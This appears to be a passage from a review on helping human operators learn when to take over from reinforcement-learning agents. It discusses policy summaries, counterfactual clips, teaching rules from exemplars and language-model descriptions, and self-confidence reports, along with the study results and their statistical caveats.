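Checking every possible summary to find the best one is impractical, because there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five episodes from 1,000 and each candidate requires training a new model. The researchers instead use a genetic algorithm, which starts from a population of random summaries. In each generation it keeps some of the best, creates new ones by mixing episodes from two good summaries, and adds some new random ones. The scores improved over successive generations for all three formulas, but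 this kind of search does not guarantee the best possible summary.

### A test with a faulty highway agent

A pilot study tested whether people could match a summary to the right agent among others that behaved very differently. Participants saw summaries with high, middling or low scores, and judged mainly by collisions. If a summary contained a crash, they tended to pick an agent that crashed, whatever its speed or lane changes. Amir and Amir's participants had similarly relied on one clip of a ghost catching Pac-Man. An operator who reasons like this could learn from one crash that the agent is dangerous but miss that it is dangerous only in one lane. Menkes and colleagues suggest that the scores may need extra rules to allow for such reactions. Pilot participants also found seven episodes too long, so the main study used five.

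For the main study, the researchers showed 160 participants a five-episode summary of the highway agent that fails in the leftmost lane. The summary had either a high or a low action score. Participants then answered ten questions, each of which showed two driving scenes that paused after a while and asked in which one they would take over. In five questions, one scene stopped just before the agent acted badly. The other five had no clear answer, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

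Participants who had seen a high-scoring summary answered significantly better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognize that the leftmost lane needed intervention. If the groups were the same size and the test was two-sided, this p-value corresponds to a modest difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation.

This is among the few studies to test whether clips teach people in which region to take over from an agent. The researchers tested only the action score on this task, so the uncertainty and value scores might work better or worse. The comparison group saw summaries with poor action scores, so the result supports using the score to rank summaries but doesn't show that it improves on existing methods. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would be the natural comparison. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which evaluates written summaries, calls it a standard video-based benchmark and compares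 its own method against it.

The result of that comparison is hard to predict. In the earlier table of invented Q-values, HIGHLIGHTS missed the leftmost lane because the agent's estimates there were almost equal. But Menkes and colleagues created the fault by replacing a well-trained policy in that lane, and the original network's Q-values might still differ enough for HIGHLIGHTS to rate a short gap there as important. HIGHLIGHTS might then have chosen the clips that participants needed.

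The questions were also easier than an operator's task. In every scored question, one of the two scenes needed a takeover, so participants only had to decide which looked worse, and guessing would be right half the time. An operator on the road has to decide whether a takeover is needed at all, and most of the time it isn't. Nobody in the study drove, bore the consequences of an unnecessary takeover or saw the result of a missed one.

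### When predictable actions hide poor results

The action score rewards a summary for making the agent's actions predictable, and a calculation for the lane example shows when this also exposes a failure. Suppose a quarter of the test states lie in the leftmost lane, where the agent always accelerates. A classifier that has learned only from the other lanes gives the agent's action a probability of 0.8 in those lanes and 0.2 in the leftmost. Its score, with natural logarithms, is

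0.75 ln 0.8 + 0.25 ln 0.2 = −0.57.

Replacing an episode with one from the leftmost lane might raise the probability there to 0.99 and lower it elsewhere to 0.75. The score would then rise to −0.22, so the search would include an episode from that lane. The fault in the study was of this kind, since it occurred in one of four lanes, looked different from the agent's other driving, and was easy to learn from a single episode.

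The summary can omit a rare fault. If only 1% of the test states were in the leftmost lane, the same replacement would lower the score only from −0.24 to −0.28. A fault can also have little effect on the score if the agent usually takes the action that causes it. Suppose the agent accelerates 99% of the time in every lane, but only the leftmost lane has gaps too short for accelerating. Episodes from the other lanes then predict its actions in the leftmost lane almost perfectly, so showing a crash would barely improve the score and the search may leave it out.

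An evaluator could avoid this by training the classifier on the summary to predict whether an episode succeeds, then scoring its predictions on other episodes. But a summary of five episodes contains only five results, so the operator would still need the measured success rate for each region.

### Taking the agent to unfamiliar states

All these methods except Choudhury and colleagues' planner choose from recorded behaviour. If an agent always starts in one part of its environment and takes nearly the same route each time, no selection from the recordings can show how it behaves elsewhere. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for distribution shift, where the situations an agent meets in use differ from those in training.

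An evaluator could place the agent directly in random states, but many of these could never occur. Frost and colleagues use a second policy, the exploratory policy, to take the agent somewhere new by actions that are possible in the environment. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent in the training environment and pause at a random moment.
2. Let the exploratory policy choose the actions for a fixed number of steps.
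3. Return control to the agent and record the rest of the run.
4. Show the viewer clips of what the agent does from there.

Viewers learn more about the agent's behaviour in use when the clips' new starting states are closer to the states it will encounter. Since an evaluator often doesn't know which states will come up, the exploratory policy is meant to visit all reachable states equally often. An evaluator who expects only small changes could restrict the policy to states near the familiar ones.

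The researchers consider five kinds of change. The table adds an invented driving example to each.

| Change between training and use | Driving example | What the clips can teach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts in a different state that was reachable in training | The car joins from another slip road | How the agent behaves from there |
| The agent starts in a state that was unreachable in training | The car starts in a tunnel missing from the simulator | Probably nothing |
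| The environment changes, but the agent's internal representation barely does | A roadside building disappears | How the agent behaves |
| Actions have different effects everywhere | The whole road is icy | Probably little |
| Actions have different effects in a few places | Wind on one bridge pushes the car into the next lane | How the agent behaves afterwards, but not that the wind will push it |

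A change in the situation can affect the result even if the agent's representation doesn't capture it. For example, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' driving agent does not distinguish an ambulance from a delivery van. A viewer who sees a clip of the agent continuing beside a van can correctly predict that it will continue beside an ambulance, but must also know that this is the wrong thing to do in order to predict the failure.

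Frost and colleagues tested only changes to the agent's starting position, in a simple grid of four connected rooms. Each participant watched ten clips and answered ten questions. One group saw random runs, another saw runs that contained the states where the policy was most certain of its action, and a third saw runs that continued from states chosen by the exploratory policy. The first two groups never saw the agent in the room where the test would place it.

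In the first task, participants saw the agent in a room where it usually fails and chose which of three continuations was the agent's. One false continuation came from a policy that always reached the goal, and the other came from a policy that failed in a visibly different way.

| Clips | Correct continuation | Participants | Correct prediction of success | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
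| Runs with critical states | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Runs after the exploratory policy | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

The exploratory policy produced significantly better answers, but only 36% were correct, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The other two groups did far worse than guessing, whereas people with no idea what the agent would do would have scored close to 33%. Most likely, their clips of familiar situations had repeatedly shown the agent reaching the goal, so they wrongly expected it to do so again and chose that continuation.

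In the second task, other participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given state in any of the four rooms. The three groups averaged between 63% and 69% correct and did not differ significantly. Each of the two agents in this task could succeed from only one room, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, a participant who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, which is higher than any group's average.

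The study had ten people per group in one task and about twenty in the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Its exploratory policy was also ideal, because the researchers had programmed it by hand to reach every part of the grid. On a real road, a policy would have to learn to explore, and the variety of its clips would be limited by how well it did so. Clips spread evenly over all reachable states also overrepresent rare situations, so they can make an agent look worse than it is in use, as can clips from a deliberate search for failures.

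### Why viewers expected success everywhere

Frost and colleagues observed informally that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere. Others assumed it would always act the same way in the same state, although its policy involved chance. The first assumption is reasonable about people, because someone who can find the way out of one room usually understands doors and goals, and will manage in the next room too. A trained agent may have learned only which moves work along its usual route, and a clip of that route would look the same either way.

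The clips may have reinforced the assumption. In the first task, the random and critical-state clips all started in the room where the agent had trained, and it typically succeeded from there. Viewers therefore saw no sign that the starting room mattered. Sequeira and Gervasio's participants had likewise misjudged their over-cautious Frogger agent after watching only favourable moments.

Missing evidence cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the second task, if the exploratory policy covered four rooms of equal size, about seven or eight of the ten clips would start in a room from which the agent could not succeed. Participants who saw these clips still scored only 69%. Perhaps they treated the failures as bad luck, or did not connect them to the starting room. Frost and colleagues add that online workers have little time to analyse an agent and probably little experience with reinforcement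 learning, and they suggest testing the method on developers.

An evaluator could make the pattern easier to notice by pairing clips that differ only in the starting room, one ending in success and the other in failure. The evaluator could also correct the assumption directly by stating that the agent had trained only from the top-left room. Frost and colleagues did not test either method.

### Altered levels in Amidar

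An evaluator can change the environment around an agent instead of steering the agent to unfamiliar states. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by covering the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. Their agent appeared to hide from enemies and dodge them cleverly. But its average score fell when they removed one enemy, which should have made the game easier, and fell further as they removed more. They concluded that the agent had used the enemies' positions as signals for its moves instead of learning a robust strategy.

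One interface shows the viewer how the agent would do if the current game were changed by adding a line to the board, marking a line as already covered, or moving the player to a different position. A green border means the agent would earn more than 75% of its average score in unaltered games, and a red border means it would earn less. The viewer therefore does not have to infer the result of each change from the agent's moves.

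A graph beside the game also traces two quantities. One is the total difference between the agent's estimated values and the rewards that it goes on to collect. The other is the distance between the current state and the most similar state in training, measured on the network's internal representation:

min over training states s′ of ‖F(s′) − F(s)‖²,

where F(s) is the output of the network's second-to-last layer. A short sentence explains what the two values imply. Computing the first requires playing the game to the end, so an operator could not use it during a real run.

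Direct editing can produce situations that no exploratory policy could reach, such as a board with an extra line. But the evaluator has to think of each change in advance, and some edited states may never occur in use. In Amidar, the researchers kept the game's rules and appearance intact and never placed the player where an enemy would catch it immediately.

Eighteen people watched three agents play, either with the full interface or with only the video. Afterwards, they looked at still images of the game and predicted how each agent would perform in the situations shown. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

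| | Video only | Full interface | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.60 | 3.32 | 0.058 |
| Acceptance | 2.67 | 4.02 | 0.03 |

The abstract reports a significant increase in both, but the increase in trust was not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The reported p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.12. People who used the full interface had received about 15 minutes of training with many examples, while the others had received less than five minutes, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

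Higher trust may also have been the wrong outcome, because these agents played poorly after small changes to the game, and a viewer who understood this might have trusted them less. Prediction is a better test of understanding, and the full interface improved predictions only slightly. Druce and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have formed a much better mental model. The acceptance questions were mostly about whether the interface would help someone understand how the agent performs in different game conditions. Participants with the full interface agreed that it would, although their predictions were hardly better than those of people who had only watched the video.

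## Teaching regions through words and practice

An operator who watches clips of the agent has to work out which feature of a scene goes with failure. An evaluator who has already measured the regions can describe that feature to the operator. The description has to fit the region, and the operator has to remember it and act on it, which usually takes practice.

### A good rule and a bad one

For the lane example, an evaluator could write this rule:

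*If the trip starts in the leftmost lane, take over for the whole trip. In tests, the car failed in about 30 of 100 trips there, and human drivers failed in about 5.*

The operator can easily see the lane before anything goes wrong. The rule's wording covers only the measured region and includes the action. Stating the two rates also makes an operator less likely to reject the rule after a chance run of successes. The agent completes three trips in a row in that lane 34% of the time, and an operator told only that "the car fails on the left" might then conclude that the rule was wrong.

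Here is a bad rule for the same region:

*Be ready to intervene when the car is on the left in demanding traffic.*

"On the left" could mean one lane or two, nobody can tell at a glance whether traffic is demanding, and "be ready" is unclear about whether to take over. The team value was 0.96 per trip with the exact rule and 0.91 with an operator who never takes over. It is 0.94 if the operator takes "on the left" to mean the two left-hand lanes. If the operator finds the traffic demanding on only half of the trips in the leftmost lane, and traffic is unrelated to the failures, it is 0.935. The vague rule is still better than none, but it can lose half of the exact rule's benefit.

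### Teaching with remembered cases

A teacher can show well-chosen cases and let the learner generalise from them, instead of stating a rule. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) choose such cases for people who decide whether to answer a question themselves or let an AI answer it. They assume that people decide by recalling similar cases.

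In the model, K(z, zᵢ) is the similarity between a new case z and a remembered example zᵢ. The example counts only if this similarity exceeds a threshold γᵢ, which sets how far the operator generalises from it. If no example counts, the operator falls back on habit. Otherwise, each example that counts adds K(z, zᵢ) to the weight of its lesson, and the operator follows the lesson with the most weight. Suppose a new trip has a similarity of 0.8 to a remembered trip in the leftmost lane, where the lesson was to take over, and 0.5 to one in the next lane, where the lesson was to leave the agent alone. If both count, the operator takes over.

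The algorithm builds the teaching set one example at a time, adding the example and threshold that most reduce a simulated learner's errors. In the strict version, all the cases an example covers must have the same best decision. With this restriction, the final set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible reduction in error, provided that people reason as the simulated learner does.

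The algorithm also needs information about where the person makes mistakes. In one simulation with 30 teaching examples, learners ended 6.4 percentage points short of ideal decisions when the algorithm had this information and 13.5 points short when it didn't. Learners given no teaching ended 16.7 points short.

In each lesson, the participant answered a question about a passage of text or left it to the AI, then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether answering or leaving it to the AI was the better choice. The participant next saw two examples from the edge of the region, one better to answer and the other better to leave to the AI, along with a list of words typical of the region. Finally, the participant wrote down a rule.

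The researchers recruited 150 online workers and simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. Fifty people took nine of these lessons. Another fifty studied examples chosen by LIME, an older method that highlights influential words. The last fifty had no lessons, but during the test they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Everyone answered 15 test questions, and the AI was right on seven of them.

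Overall scores were 58.2 with the lessons, 52.9 with LIME and 57.6 without teaching, on a 0-to-100 scale of word overlap with the correct answer. Only the untaught group could see the AI's answers, so the study can't show how much the lessons would add under equal conditions.

Of the 50 people who had the lessons, 25 wrote down the right rules, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Another 14 of those who had the lessons wrote rules that were about the wrong property, too broad or too narrow, such as "AI is good at people" when the region was musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. People with the right rules scored 62.8 and the rest 53.5, although those with the right rules may simply have been more careful.

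Even the people with the right rules often failed to follow them. They scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI. Leaving questions to it at random would have scored 46.7, because the AI was right on 7 of 15. The rules stayed on the screen throughout the test, so people can't have forgotten them. The lessons did help people recognise which questions to answer themselves. On those questions, the taught group scored 67.6 and the untaught group 57.6.

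### Describing a region by contrast

Because half of the participants had failed to describe the regions correctly, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave that job to a language model. They first record how people perform alone and when they choose to rely on the AI. An algorithm then looks for regions N where a rule would most improve on people's present habits. It measures the gain as

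G(N) = Σ_{i in N} [ loss from the present habit − loss from following the rule ].

If drivers already take over at roadworks, a rule about roadworks has no gain, however often the agent fails there.

Each region is a neighbourhood in a space where similar images or texts lie close together. It must have a minimum size and a minimum gain, and the same decision should be best for most of its cases. The language model describes the region using captions of 15 examples from inside it and 5 from outside. The algorithm then finds the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst, adds both, and asks for a new description. For a set of night-time highway images without cars, the first description didn't mention that there were no cars, because captions rarely mention what is missing. After two more rounds, the description included an "uncongested highway".

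In another test, the model described a set of images as "fruit" when given only examples from inside the set, and as "apple" when also given examples from outside it. On average, though, similarity to the correct word rose only from 65.1 to 67.0 with outside examples and to 68.0 after ten rounds of refinement, with standard errors of about 3.

The regions were also uncertain. When the researchers simulated people and AIs with known strengths and weaknesses, the regions the algorithm found matched the true ones with scores between 0.02 and 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Following the resulting rules can still reduce errors, but the rules may not mark the exact boundaries of a weakness.

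In the lessons, participants tried an example from a region, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then saw the region's description, the recommended decision and the success rates of people and AI. Afterwards they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. In one task, participants said whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light, with 20 test images per condition. In the other, they answered 15 multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. During the test, the recommendations appeared beside the AI's answer. Each group in the table had about 50 people.

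| | Traffic lights | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| After lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| After practice without descriptions, on regions from another method | 80.4% | – |

For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points over working with the AI without any teaching (p = 0.042, corrected for multiple comparisons), or about one more correct image in 20. No other condition was significantly better than no teaching. But the lessons beat practice without descriptions by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9. The study therefore provides evidence that the lessons as a whole helped, but it does not establish whether the descriptions added anything to practice with feedback.

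The lessons did not help with the questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that little was left to teach, because the AI was much better than the people and its explanations often revealed its uncertainty. All groups had also read a card listing the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on some kinds of case, so even the people who received no lessons knew something about its weaknesses.

### From separate answers to takeovers

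In both studies, a person's answer about one image had no effect on the next. But an agent's actions determine which states come next, so an evaluator must change these methods in several ways to use them for takeovers.

Finding the best decision for each example takes more work for driving states than for images, where the evaluator only has to compare the person's and the AI's answers with the correct one. For a driving state, the evaluator has to compare the expected returns with and without a takeover. These are averages over random outcomes, so the evaluator needs repeated runs with the agent driving and with a human driving. Human runs are expensive, so it will usually be more practical to estimate the human's success rate for a whole region than for each state.

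How similar two images look is also a poor guide to whether they call for the same takeover decision. Two camera images one second apart look nearly identical, but a takeover may prevent a crash in the first and come too late in the second. A rule such as "Take over when the car has braked too late" would identify failures accurately but prevent none of them. The teaching example should therefore be the moment when the car enters the region, and the rule should describe what the operator can see then.

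A takeover can also lead to states that the evaluator never tested, because measurements from the agent's own runs cover only the states it reaches by itself. For example, an operator who steers out of the leftmost lane may hand back control with a shorter gap to the car ahead than the agent would have kept. The evaluator has to run the agent from such handover states too, and the rule should include when to return control.

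Feedback from a single trip can also be misleading. The agent succeeds in 70% of trips in the leftmost lane, so a random practice trip would contradict the rule more often than support it. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) avoid this by choosing practice examples for which the region's recommendation is correct. With the driving agent, that would mean showing only failed trips, and operators would come to expect a failure every time. An evaluator could instead pause a simulator as the car enters the lane, ask the trainee for a decision, and then show the results of many runs from that point, such as 14 successes in 20 for the agent and 19 in 20 for human drivers. Neither study tested such an exercise.

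### Written descriptions of sequential agents

Research on agents that act step by step has so far focused on generating descriptions rather than teaching takeover rules. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to summarise an agent's behaviour. A program converts every observation and action in 50 runs into text, which GPT-4 Turbo condenses into a summary. Because the summaries vary, SySLLM generates ten and keeps one that is fairly typical.

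The experts, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning, watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. The generated summaries covered 81% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 82% of the generated points, with partial matches counting half. Every expert who reviewed the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles" rejected it. Some other rejected points may have accurately described behaviour that the short video didn't show.

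The user study compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. Of the 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent. But when they had to pick out the described agent from three short videos, accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three agents. For one agent, which could see only nearby squares, readers of the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

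Participants' comments suggest why the text was popular. Some liked that it explained why the agent turned at odd places, and one praised it for describing information "that isn't visible in the video". The language model had received only descriptions of observations and actions, so any reason it gave was a guess that readers couldn't check against the video. The agent with limited sight failed in 23% of runs. Admoni and colleagues list its habit of following the right-hand wall among their insights, but not the layouts in which it fails, which an operator would most need to know.

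A description can also come from experiments on the agent. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) presents an algorithm that produces statements of the form "if these conditions hold, the agent can reach this result". In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, one statement is, in effect, that a player next to a living monster can defeat it. The algorithm first translates recorded play into terms the user knows and treats each change as a possible capability. It then tests the conditions by placing the agent in one state and asking it to reach another. If the agent can defeat a living monster, for example, the algorithm discards any description that requires the monster to be dead already.

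Participants in a user study answered questions about the agent faster and more accurately with these descriptions than with a list of its basic actions. But the method assumes that actions have no random effects and that the agent sees the whole state. Verma and colleagues tested it on hand-written policies and search programs, not on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its descriptions also cannot include a success rate. The highway agent can complete a trip in the leftmost lane but fails 30% of the time, so saying that it *can* do so would be true but would not help the operator decide whether to rely on it there.

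Real robots rarely meet those assumptions. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) compared seven robot policies at seven universities. Local evaluators chose their own tasks, ran two policies without knowing which they were, and explained their preference in writing. After 612 comparisons, one AI model sorted the tasks into categories and another wrote a report on each policy's strengths and weaknesses. The second model had to cite recorded runs for every claim, and the reports included the videos.

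The categories agreed with a human expert's for 94.6% of 448 samples. The researchers also checked the report's claims about which kinds of task the best policy did better or worse on than the other policies, and the win rates supported most of them. But a policy can be the best at opening drawers and still fail to open most of them. An operator would need the policy's success rate and a comparison with human control. Citations help readers catch invented events, but two videos of failures don't show how many times the policy failed.

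### Correcting wrong demonstrations

Practice may work better if learners have to find a mistake. School pupils who explain and correct wrong solutions tend to remember mathematics better. The thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested whether this also holds for robot policies. In two grid games, 39 participants watched a robot choose the best route, for example by weighing a detour against the penalty for crossing mud. They then practised on new grids in one of three ways. One group predicted the robot's route, and a second also explained its predictions. The third saw a wrong route, explained the error and then gave the correct route with reasons. The wrong routes were based on common mistakes in an earlier study. In all three groups, anyone who gave a wrong answer saw it beside the correct one.

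Thirty people returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. On average, the two groups that had written explanations gave more correct answers than in the first test, and the group that had only predicted routes gave fewer. Narayan concludes that wrong demonstrations and explanations improve retention, but the differences between groups were far from significant (p = 0.59 for correct answers and p = 0.23 for how much worse the chosen routes were than the best ones). The results supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses. Route choices improved most among the people who only explained their predictions, so correcting errors may add no benefit beyond that of explaining. With between 8 and 12 people per group at the second test, the study could also have missed a real benefit.

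The written explanations cast some doubt on the idea that people reason from the nearest remembered case. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 argued mainly from the robot's costs and rewards, and only two mainly from earlier examples. The 15 also predicted routes better than most of the others. But these robots always acted optimally. Reasoning from rewards would work less well for a faulty agent such as the one on the highway.

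The wrong routes were ones the robot would never take. An operator also has to learn the mistakes the agent really makes, and could confuse the two. A safer exercise might show a recording of an operator making a wrong decision, such as taking over in the second lane, and ask the trainee to correct it.

### Checking a rule before teaching it

Operators act on their own reading of a rule, which may cover a different region from the one the evaluator measured. The evaluator can test this by showing people a range of situations, asking them where the rule applies, and measuring the agent's success in the situations they pick. An average success rate can make a rule seem correct when its wording is too broad. Suppose operators are told to take over "on the left" and apply the phrase to two lanes. The agent's success rate across both is 84%, below the takeover threshold of 90%, so the rule seems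 right. But the rate is 70% in one lane and 98% in the other, so the rule should cover only the first. The evaluator can look for a situation that fits the words but lies outside the region, then rewrite the rule to exclude it, an approach suggested by the search for contrasting examples in the 2023 study by Mozannar and colleagues.

A language model describing where an agent fails may invent a reason for the failures, so the evaluator should check any reason it gives. For example, it might say that a car fails in the leftmost lane "because it misjudges merging traffic". The evaluator can compare the failure rate in that lane with and without merging cars, and should delete the clause if the rates are about the same. If the unsupported clause stays in, operators may take over only when they see a car merging. Reasons that can't be tested against recorded runs are best left out, even though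 readers like them.

Some accurate rules are impossible to apply without already knowing the answer. The card in the traffic-light study listed the AI's accuracy as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none, so participants had to know whether an image contained traffic lights to know which figure applied. Drivers would have the same problem with a rule to take over "when the car is about to misjudge the gap".

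Even good rules compete for the operator's memory. Bansal and colleagues found that teams did worse when an AI's errors followed two patterns instead of one, and the studies by Mozannar and colleagues taught between seven and ten regions in a single session. An evaluator can rank rules by how much each adds to the team value. The rule about the leftmost lane adds 0.05 per trip. In the invented motorcycle example, cut-ins happened on 2% of trips in one of the good lanes, which accounts for a quarter of all trips, and the agent failed half the time. If a takeover would raise the score from 0.50 to 0.90, a rule about them adds

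0.25 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.002 per trip.

The second rule lowers the team value if learning it makes the operator forget the first rule on more than 4% of trips in the leftmost lane. The ranking would change if failures with motorcycles were much more serious.

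## Reporting the agent's confidence during operation

An operator who knows that the agent is weak in the leftmost lane still has to notice when the car is in it. A display can help by showing the measured success rate for the car's current region. It can also show minor rules that aren't worth memorising when they apply. For example, the rule about motorcycles added only 0.002 per trip, but the display could show it just when a motorcycle cuts in.

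A display like this works only in regions that an evaluator has measured. Elsewhere, software can simulate how the agent would continue from its current state and report the outcomes. This can warn of a state that nobody tested or taught, provided the simulation is accurate for that state.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe a framework for these reports called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. It has five factors:

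| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How do the expected results compare with the evaluator's standard? |
| Solver quality | How close does the agent's policy come to one from a trusted method? |
| Model validity | Does the agent's model of the world fit what happens in reality? |
| Alignment with user intent | Do the rewards and task description match what the user wants? |
| Past experience | How did the agent do in similar tasks before? |

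The researchers worked out formulas for the first two and only sketched the others.

For the outcome assessment, the software runs the agent many times in simulation and records a result z for each run, such as the total reward. The evaluator sets a standard z*, the lowest acceptable result. The software then averages how far the runs exceed the standard and how far they fall short of it:

U = E[ max(z − z*, 0) ] and L = E[ max(z* − z, 0) ].

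In its simplest form, the score is

(U − L) / (U + L),

which runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when none does. Suppose the standard is 0, and half of the runs end with −5 and half with 25. Then U = 12.5, L = 2.5 and the score is 10/15 = 0.67. The agent falls short half the time, but the score is positive because its gains are five times as large as its losses.

Since U − L is the average result minus the standard, the score is positive exactly when the average result is above the standard. Operators can therefore use the score to decide when to take over if the evaluator sets the standard to the value of human control, which is 0.90 in the lane example. In the leftmost lane, U = 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 and L = 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, so the score is −0.59. In the other lanes, the score is 0.69. With a standard of 0.5, the leftmost lane would score 0.40, and an operator relying on that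 score would wrongly leave the agent in control.

The score can also hide a rare disaster. A 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 19.8 also give a score of 0.67. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest, among other things, calculating the score against several standards. Where a failure means a crash, the display should also show the probability of failure.

Solver quality helps explain a low outcome score. In one of the researchers' examples, a delivery truck has to evade a motorcycle gang that steals its cargo. Every simulated run ended below the standard, so the outcome score was −1. The runs failed because the program had stopped computing the truck's policy too early, not because of the road network. More computing time could fix that, but it would not help if the roads offered no escape.

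### What people do with the reports

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested outcome reports on 155 online participants. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid with craters, which ended the task, and debris, which could throw the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants could drive the robot by hand, let it drive itself, take over for just a few squares or abort the task. They started each task with 5 points and lost 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move by hand. Driving 30 squares by hand therefore left 2 points, which was better on average than letting the robot drive only if it would fail more than 60% of the time.

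Before some tasks, the screen showed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". One group saw labels from "very bad" to "very good" based on 100 simulated runs, and another saw random labels. Both groups also did tasks without any report. Some of the robots chose half of their moves at random.

Participants had significantly fewer failures with the simulation-based reports than with no report, and they aborted more often. The effect is reported as moderate (0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the paper's test statistic implies about 0.15, which is small. The test also treated every task as independent, although each person did about eight tasks. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly (p = 0.06 for the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability), which is reasonable because a report should change when people rely on a robot without making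 them trust it more in general. Trust did vary by about one standard deviation with how well the robot drove.

Participants drove more themselves when the label was "bad" or "very bad", and they tended to follow the label even when it was wrong. A wrong report can therefore do harm. Some of the simulation-based labels may have been wrong as well, because the paper describes simulations only of the proper policy, even for robots that drove partly at random. (Anyone who repeats the study should use the 2024 formula above. The one printed in the 2022 paper, taken literally, never gives a negative score.)

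Israelsen and colleagues also summarise a study in which 255 people approved or cancelled truck deliveries. Those who saw both the outcome and solver-quality reports completed significantly more deliveries than the other groups, but their trust was only slightly higher. According to the same paper, a study with a physical robot had similar findings.

### When to reassess

A report from before the start can soon be out of date, but repeating the simulation at every step may take too much computing power. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, repeat it only when something unexpected happens:

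1. Before the task, the software simulates the agent, reports an initial confidence, and stores the predicted distribution of certain variables at each step.
2. At each step of the real task, it compares the observed values with those predictions.
3. For each variable, it calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all values less likely than the observed one.
4. If the lowest index is 0.05 or less, the software simulates the rest of the task from the current state, stores the new predictions and reports the new confidence.

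Suppose the software predicts no cars nearby with probability 0.50, one with 0.30, two with 0.16 and three with 0.04. If the sensor detects one car, the index (the total probability of the less likely values) is 0.20, and the software keeps its old report. If the sensor detects two, the index is 0.04 and the software reassesses its confidence, although it had given two cars a probability of 0.16. In this example, it would reassess at 20% of steps even if the predicted probabilities were accurate. An ordinary significance test also includes the probability of the observed value, and doing so here would limit reassessment to the 4% of steps with three cars. But an unnecessary reassessment mostly wastes computing time, because the new confidence should be close to the old one.

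The researchers tested the method on a simulated delivery agent trained by reinforcement learning on a grid without obstacles. They then added craters and dust, which the policy had never learned to avoid. The simulation used to produce the confidence report included the known obstacles, so it could predict failures that the agent's value estimates would probably have missed. At the start, the software chose whichever of three destinations had the highest confidence. Each condition had 100 deliveries.

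When the obstacles stayed in place, a single assessment at the start worked as well as repeated ones, and both worked better than choosing a destination at random. When the obstacles moved without warning at step 10, the agent completed significantly more deliveries with repeated assessments than with a single assessment or random choice. In a second experiment, confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished. No people took part, so it is unknown whether an operator would notice the new report in time.

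### Confidence from a wrong model

The main objection to these reports is that if the simulation is wrong, the agent will be confident in the wrong places. Suppose the simulator contains only polite drivers, and the agent succeeds in 98% of simulated trips in every lane. The leftmost lane then scores 0.69 instead of −0.59, and an operator who follows the report lets the agent drive in the one lane where it needs help. If the agent also learned in that simulator, the same mistake affects both its driving and its confidence.

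Israelsen and colleagues reply that a low score on the model-validity factor should cast doubt on the outcome assessment. They propose recording real states, actions and results, then testing how well the model explains them. But they haven't built this factor in full, and before the first trip on a new road network there would be no records to test the model against. They concede that the framework's internal checks give only "limited protection" against unwarranted confidence.

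The surprise index implements part of this factor, and how much it helps depends on what is wrong with the model. In the delivery experiment, only the map was out of date. The simulation had the right rules of movement, so it became accurate again once the sensor detected the new obstacles. On an icy road, a model that assumes a dry surface would repeat its mistake in every new simulation. The car would keep sliding further than predicted while the reported confidence stayed high. After repeated surprises, it would be safer for the software to withdraw the confidence figure and alert the operator.

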